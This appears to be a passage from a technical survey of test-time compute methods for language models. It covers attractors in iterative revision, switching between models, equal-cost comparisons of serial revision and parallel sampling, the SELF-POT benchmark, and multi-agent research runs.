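Each procedure ran on gpt-oss-120b and two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. None of the models had extra training for the procedures. The problems were 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder mathematics questions and 100 puzzles based on games, which made 27 combinations of procedure, model and problem set.

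A set of answers is called an attractor here if a run tends to enter it and then has less than a 10% chance of leaving it in any given round. To identify attractors, a small model summarised every answer, similar summaries were grouped, and the frequency of moves between groups was estimated. When new continuations were later drawn from inside the attractors, more than 90% stayed inside in almost every combination.

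On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within the first four rounds, counting the initial answer as the first. The rate ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b with reasoning cache on the games to 89% for the same model with recursive self-aggregation on the olympiad questions. Runs solved hardly any new problems after entering an attractor.

Many attractors contain right answers, so settling into one isn't always a failure. One olympiad question asks for the smallest $n$ such that any $n$ diagonals of a convex polygon with 1,001 sides have a total length at least as great as that of all the other diagonals combined. One run gave the right answer, 499,000, at the start and kept it, which counts as entering an attractor. Another run made a different mistake in each of its first three rounds, then defended the false claim that a regular polygon is the worst case from the fourth round on.

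Rance and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing pairs of runs that tackled the same problem and both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other did not. Only one of the two attractors in each such pair was all wrong, so at least 7.7% of attractors held only wrong answers even though the model could have reached a right one. Since about three quarters of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the bad ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison misses problems on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers.

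The proposed remedy is to pick one of the three models at random for each call, in the hope that when one model keeps repeating an answer, another will reject it. The average share of runs that settled within four rounds was 53% with gpt-oss-120b alone and 32% with switching. Runs with switching also found right answers to more problems, by 3.3 points, than the same number of independent samples from the same three models.

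The two weaker models didn't achieve this by solving problems themselves, since replacing some of the gpt-oss-120b answers with theirs in independent sampling slightly lowered coverage. Rewording the question or raising the temperature didn't clearly help either, which suggests that runs get stuck because of tendencies specific to a model rather than a lack of randomness.

In one hand-picked example, gpt-oss-120b kept answering 17,424 to a number theory question because it wrongly included some even numbers. Gemma's answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. When gpt-oss-120b had to reconcile the two answers, it found the inconsistency, moved to another wrong answer, 263, and then reached the right one, 69,169.

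Switching also moves runs away from right answers. With recursive self-aggregation, gpt-oss-120b alone was more likely than a fixed mixture to keep a right answer once it had one, and its final answers were more accurate. Using the weaker models occasionally at the start and phasing them out by the last round raised final accuracy above that of gpt-oss-120b alone, by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions and 2.3 points on the games.

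How often runs settle depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract coloured-grid puzzles, between 8% and 26% of runs with a single model settled into an attractor within four rounds. The experiments did not include frontier models, which may be better at noticing that they are defending the same mistake.

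## Serial and parallel sampling at equal cost, and combined

A user with a fixed amount of compute for a problem can use it for one long chain of thought, many separate answers, or a mixture of the two. Researchers who compared these options using equal compute reached opposite conclusions. They measured compute in different ways, and some of the chains they extended had already reached an answer, while others had run out of tokens partway.

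### What to hold equal

The simplest measure of cost is the number of tokens the model writes. But a token late in a chain takes more arithmetic than an early one, because the model's attention covers everything before it. In a standard transformer whose layers are $d$ numbers wide, attention to $t$ earlier tokens adds roughly $t/6d$ to the arithmetic that a token would otherwise need. For a whole chain of $L$ tokens, this gives

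$$\text{arithmetic} \propto L\left(1 + \frac{L}{12d}\right)$$

A model with 32 billion parameters might have a width of about 5,000. For that model, one chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 35% more arithmetic than four chains of 8,000 tokens each. Comparing the two methods at equal arithmetic is therefore a stricter test for long chains than comparing them at equal token counts.

But providers usually charge a flat rate per token, so a long chain written in one call costs no more than several short ones of the same total length. Repeated revision costs more because each new call includes the earlier attempts, and the provider charges for reading them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent low-cost model, costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written at peak rates. The table compares two ways of writing 24,576 tokens with it, assuming 100 tokens per second and no discount for text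 the provider has already processed.

| | Six separate answers | Six rounds, each reading all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Earlier tokens read | 0 | 61,440 |
| Price | 2.9 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Waiting time | 41 seconds | 246 seconds |

Parallel sampling has its greatest advantage in waiting time, because separate answers can be generated at the same time. *UniT* (2026), a study of models that generate and revise images, recommends serial revision for quality and parallel sampling for speed. In that study, four rounds of revision matched the best of ten separate images while using 2.5 times fewer images. That count excludes the model calls used to choose among the separate images and to judge the revisions.

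Calls to a model or scorer that judges answers can add a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of extra computation at test time. Seven used such a judge, but only two of those counted its calls toward the compute budget.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) argue that no single number can represent the budget. They recommend reporting resources separately when one can't be converted into another, and treating the prompt, the selection rule and the stopping rule as parts of the system under test. A comparison also needs a definition of success, because different methods can score best on coverage and on the accuracy of a submitted answer, even when they use exactly the same resources.

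### Two early studies

Much of this research starts from a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. It compared parallel sampling with revision on mathematics problems, using models without o1-style reasoning training. Yang and colleagues summarise it as showing that a smaller model with well-allocated computation can match a much larger one on problems the smaller model already solves some of the time. Hariri and colleagues cite it as showing that adjusting computation to a problem's difficulty can work better than using a fixed number of samples. Snell and colleagues measured computation in samples and arithmetic operations, but did not count the computation used to select an answer.

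Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to make a chain of thought longer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They controlled the length of the model's reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the end marker.

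In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Accuracy rose by three points on GPQA Diamond and by 0.4 points on MATH-500. The AIME improvement levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing the model to continue too often could lead to repetitive loops.

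Muennighoff and colleagues also plotted their results beside a majority vote over up to 64 samples from the original Qwen model, which solved only 26.7% of the AIME problems with a single answer. The plot therefore mixes the effect of longer reasoning with that of the fine-tuning. A fair comparison would use a majority vote over the fine-tuned model's own answers.

### Three comparisons with different winners

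Later in 2025, three papers compared serial and parallel methods more directly. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) favoured parallel sampling, while *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) favoured serial revision. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) tested two puzzles and found that a different method did better on each.

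| Study | Serial method | Parallel method | Held equal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 forced continuations of a finished chain | 10 separate answers | Tokens written | Parallel |
| Sharma and Chopra | 3, 6 or 9 rounds of up to 4,096 tokens | 3, 6 or 9 separate chains of up to 4,096 tokens | Token allowance | Serial in 43 of 45 settings |
| Qin and colleagues, Countdown | One chain with backtracking | Many direct solutions | Arithmetic | Parallel |
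| Qin and colleagues, Sudoku | One chain with backtracking | Many direct solutions | Arithmetic | Serial |

Zeng and colleagues used 90 AIME problems to test several early reasoning models, including an early version of QwQ and three smaller models trained on R1's answers. They let each model finish, removed its final answer, and added either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave a higher probability. They repeated this 40 times.

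QwQ and the smallest R1-trained model steadily lost accuracy as they continued. Three stronger models improved at first and then fluctuated. In every model, revision turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time. The R1-trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters kept a wrong first answer in at least 70% of cases.

For the same number of tokens, separate answers raised coverage much more than revision did, which makes sense if most revisions repeat the original answer. The results for submitted answers were more mixed. Revision helped the 32-billion-parameter model until it had written about 10,000 tokens, when two separate answers were still too few for a useful vote. With more computation, voting did better, and the model's accuracy rose from about 60% with two answers to 73% with sixteen.

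Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA Diamond. In each round of serial revision, they gave the model its previous reasoning and asked it to look for gaps and errors. They then combined the answers from the rounds with a weighted vote. Serial revision beat separate chains in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where it scored 76.7% with six rounds of revision and 30.0% with six separate chains.

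Some of these figures are uncertain because the AIME sets are small and two of the paper's tables give different results for the same settings. For gpt-oss-120b with six rounds on the 2024 AIME, one table gives 66.7% and the other gives at most 56.7%, which is the parallel score. The overall pattern is too consistent for such errors to explain it, but the token limit probably explains much of it.

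Qin and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to control what the models learned. A backtracking model learned from complete records of depth-first searches, including the wrong turns. A direct model learned from correct solutions only and made many attempts at each test puzzle. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku because solutions are very easy to check.

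On Countdown, the backtracking model learned to imitate the depth-first search that supplied its training chains, which was inefficient and solved only 57% of the puzzles within its limit. Enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because a larger model could only imitate the same search more faithfully. The direct model found better strategies and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.

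On Sudoku, the search that supplied the training chains solved nearly every puzzle. The backtracking model was ahead at every size tested, though its lead shrank as the budget grew. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two puzzles partly to depth. A Countdown solution with four numbers has three steps, so a fresh attempt has a fair chance of getting them all right. The hard Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit makes the whole attempt fail.

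### Why the results conflict

Zeng and colleagues extended chains that had already reached an answer within a limit of 32,000 tokens. Many of Sharma and Chopra's chains must have been cut off before reaching one, because their limit was 4,096 tokens, which is very little for an AIME problem. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below about 16,000 tokens substantially lowered their models' accuracy on the same kind of problem. When the limit cuts off a separate chain, its work is lost, but a round of revision that is cut off can be continued in the next round. Much of the serial advantage may therefore come from letting the model finish its first attempt.

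The size of the gaps fits this explanation. Averaged over all models and numbers of rounds, serial revision led by about 19 points on the two AIME exams but by only 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, whose questions usually need less written work. The result is useful for systems that limit each call to 4,096 tokens, but it doesn't show that revising a finished answer is better than sampling a new one.

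Whether serial or parallel sampling is more accurate can depend on how the chains start. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all chains begin with a false assumption and never produce a right guess, while in the other half each guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose also that the model can always tell whether a guess is right, and that each chain needs preparatory work before its first guess that takes as much compute as five guesses. A compute budget equal to 40 guesses can then be divided as follows.

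| Number of chains | Guesses in each | Chance of finding the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 73% |
| 4 | 5 | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

With a fixed compute budget, the best split between the number of chains and their length depends on how much work a problem needs before the first useful guess and how often a chain gets stuck on a bad start. If four chains work best, a comparison with one longer chain will favor parallel sampling, while a comparison with eight shorter chains will favor longer chains, and both results are correct for the range tested.

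Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B gained most from serial revision. On the AIME exams, their average gains were about 30 and 34 points, compared with 7 and 10 for the two gpt-oss models. The Qwen versions were tuned to follow instructions rather than to write very long chains of thought, whereas the gpt-oss models had reasoning training. A model that already checks its work at length before answering should gain less from being told to check it again.

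The requests also differed. A single "Wait" gives a model no guidance, whereas Sharma and Chopra asked the model to review specific weaknesses. They also took a vote over all the rounds, so a bad last revision could not by itself ruin the result. Zeng and colleagues submitted the answer from the last revision.

The accuracy of the check also matters. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which revision beat best-of-$n$ selection only when the feedback was more than 90% accurate.

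The puzzle results depend partly on measuring compute by the amount of arithmetic. The Countdown models had 17 million parameters, so their layers were probably only a few hundred numbers wide. By the formula above, a chain of 4,096 tokens takes about 76% more arithmetic than sixteen chains of 256 tokens in a model 400 wide, but only about 6% more in a model 5,000 wide. Backtracking would therefore be at much less of a disadvantage in the same experiment with a large model.

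Further training can again change which model does better. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the search it was originally trained on, because it could now depart from that search. The direct model's first-attempt accuracy rose greatly, to just over 40%, but its attempts became so alike that drawing more of them helped much less. Qin and colleagues also improved the backtracking model without reinforcement learning, by leaving one step of each search out of its training chains. The model learned to do that step without writing it down and then roughly matched the direct model.

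### Charging for every call

Yang and colleagues designed SELF-POT, a benchmark published in October 2026, to compare such methods across several kinds of task, counting every model call toward the cost. It contains 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated apps and 30 in a computer terminal. The researchers fixed the test set before running any methods.

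Five low-cost reasoning models took part. Each answered once, with an allowance of 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, so truncation was much less of a problem than with a limit of 4,096. The models then tried up to three other methods:

- Two answers, with a majority vote in mathematics. In programming, the system kept the program that passed more of the examples supplied with the problem.
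- Three answers, with the same model as judge.
- One answer, followed by a critique and, if the critique found a problem, a revision.

The second and third methods had four times the allowance of a single answer. In the app and terminal tasks, actions change the environment, so the parallel methods compared plans and carried out only one. Only two models ran the revision method, because a full critique didn't fit in the others' context windows. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to answering once, in percentage points.

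| Task | Two answers | Three answers and a judge | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Simulated apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The 8.6-point loss in programming is misleading because it came mostly from selection calls that returned no usable choice, as with GLM-5 in the earlier example. Across the five models, this method produced 376 correct submissions out of 500. Submitting the first available program whenever the judge failed would have raised that to 437, turning the loss into a 3.6-point gain at no extra cost.

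Choosing programs by testing them on the supplied examples, instead of using the judge, would have done better still. With the same programs, that rule gives correct submissions in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one program was correct, and it costs 12% to 49% less. Running a program on an example gives real evidence about whether it works, and few mathematics problems offer a similar check.

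In mathematics, judging the same three answers was only slightly better than voting on them. With the first available answer as a fallback, judging gave 186 correct submissions out of 292, compared with 182 for voting. That difference could easily be due to chance, and voting was 12% to 21% cheaper.

Failed calls affected the app tasks too. With gpt-oss-120b, 117 of 160 attempts had a failed stage, and with MiniMax M2.5, 159 did. Many of these runs never carried out a plan, so the scores are weak evidence of whether comparing plans would help if the system worked.

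The allowances were upper limits, and the methods used quite different amounts. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 60 mathematics problems show why this difference matters. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, answered each problem once for comparison.

| Model and method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | 9.6 cents |
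| Flash, two answers | 47 | 9.8 cents |
| Flash, three answers and a vote | 50 | 14.4 cents |
| Flash, three answers and a judge | 52 | 17.6 cents |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | 10.3 cents |

Revision and the judge had the same allowance, but the judge cost almost twice as much. At nearly equal cost, revision solved one more problem than sampling two separate answers, a negligible difference. This comparison is also a weak test of parallel sampling, because two answers are too few for a useful vote.

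Opus solved more problems than any of the Flash methods and cost less than the two best of them. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, when three Flash answers with a judge cost 8.8 cents. That is less than the cost of one Opus answer, but the method is still less accurate. The order was reversed in programming, where a single Flash answer solved 99 of 100 problems at 1.3 cents each, so extra samples from the other low-cost models were never the cheapest way to reach high accuracy. For users who are free to change models, the choice of model can matter more than the choice between serial and parallel computation.

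### Comparing and revising several chains

A system can also draw several answers and have the model compare them to write better ones. In recursive self-aggregation, described in the previous section, the model bases each of the 12 answers in a new round on three chosen at random from the round before. The system submits a random answer from the last round.

Suppose only one of the 12 answers is right. Each new answer has a 25% chance of having it among the three it draws on, so on average three of the next 12 will, and there is only a 3% chance that none does. Let $q$ be the probability that the model adopts the right answer when it reads it beside two wrong ones. If the model never finds the right answer afresh, the expected number of right answers in the next round is

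$$12 \times \frac{3}{12} \times q = 3q$$

The right answer tends to spread when $q$ is above one third, the accuracy of choosing among the three at random, and to disappear when $q$ is below it. The method can therefore recover a right answer that a majority vote would lose, provided the model judges better than chance. It will also spread a common mistake if that mistake looks more convincing than the right answer.

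Rance and colleagues ran five rounds, producing 60 answers, and compared their coverage with that of 60 separate answers. With gpt-oss-120b alone, neither recursive self-aggregation nor the two purely serial methods consistently beat separate sampling. Switching at random between models gave these methods the advantage in coverage described earlier. The effects were similar when they matched the methods by cost instead of by number of answers.

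The mixture worked best when the strongest model generated most of the answers. For recursive self-aggregation, coverage was highest when gpt-oss-120b generated about five in six answers and two weaker models the rest. Switching also helped when the second model was strong (Qwen3-235B), so the benefit doesn't depend on using weak models.

### Teams of agents on research problems

AI laboratories now combine serial and parallel work on a much larger scale. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack its model had found on a proposed digital signature standard. According to the LessWrong post *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the work took several agents about 60 hours in a shared system and cost $100,000. A person managed the project without contributing specialist knowledge, and the key idea came from two agents working together.

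In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, the same number as a thousand chains of 31,000 tokens each. In the first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, and reviewed one another's work.

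Anthropic notes that the second session went much deeper, but the session also had many agents working in parallel, programs to test their conjectures, and reviewers for their arguments. Any of these could explain its success, so this single run doesn't show that depth matters more than breadth.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. We can't tell from its length how many attempts Claude made or how long it worked. But a proof checker removes the selection problem that limits parallel sampling on ordinary questions,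 because once a step is stated precisely in Lean, any number of chains can attempt it and only one has to succeed.
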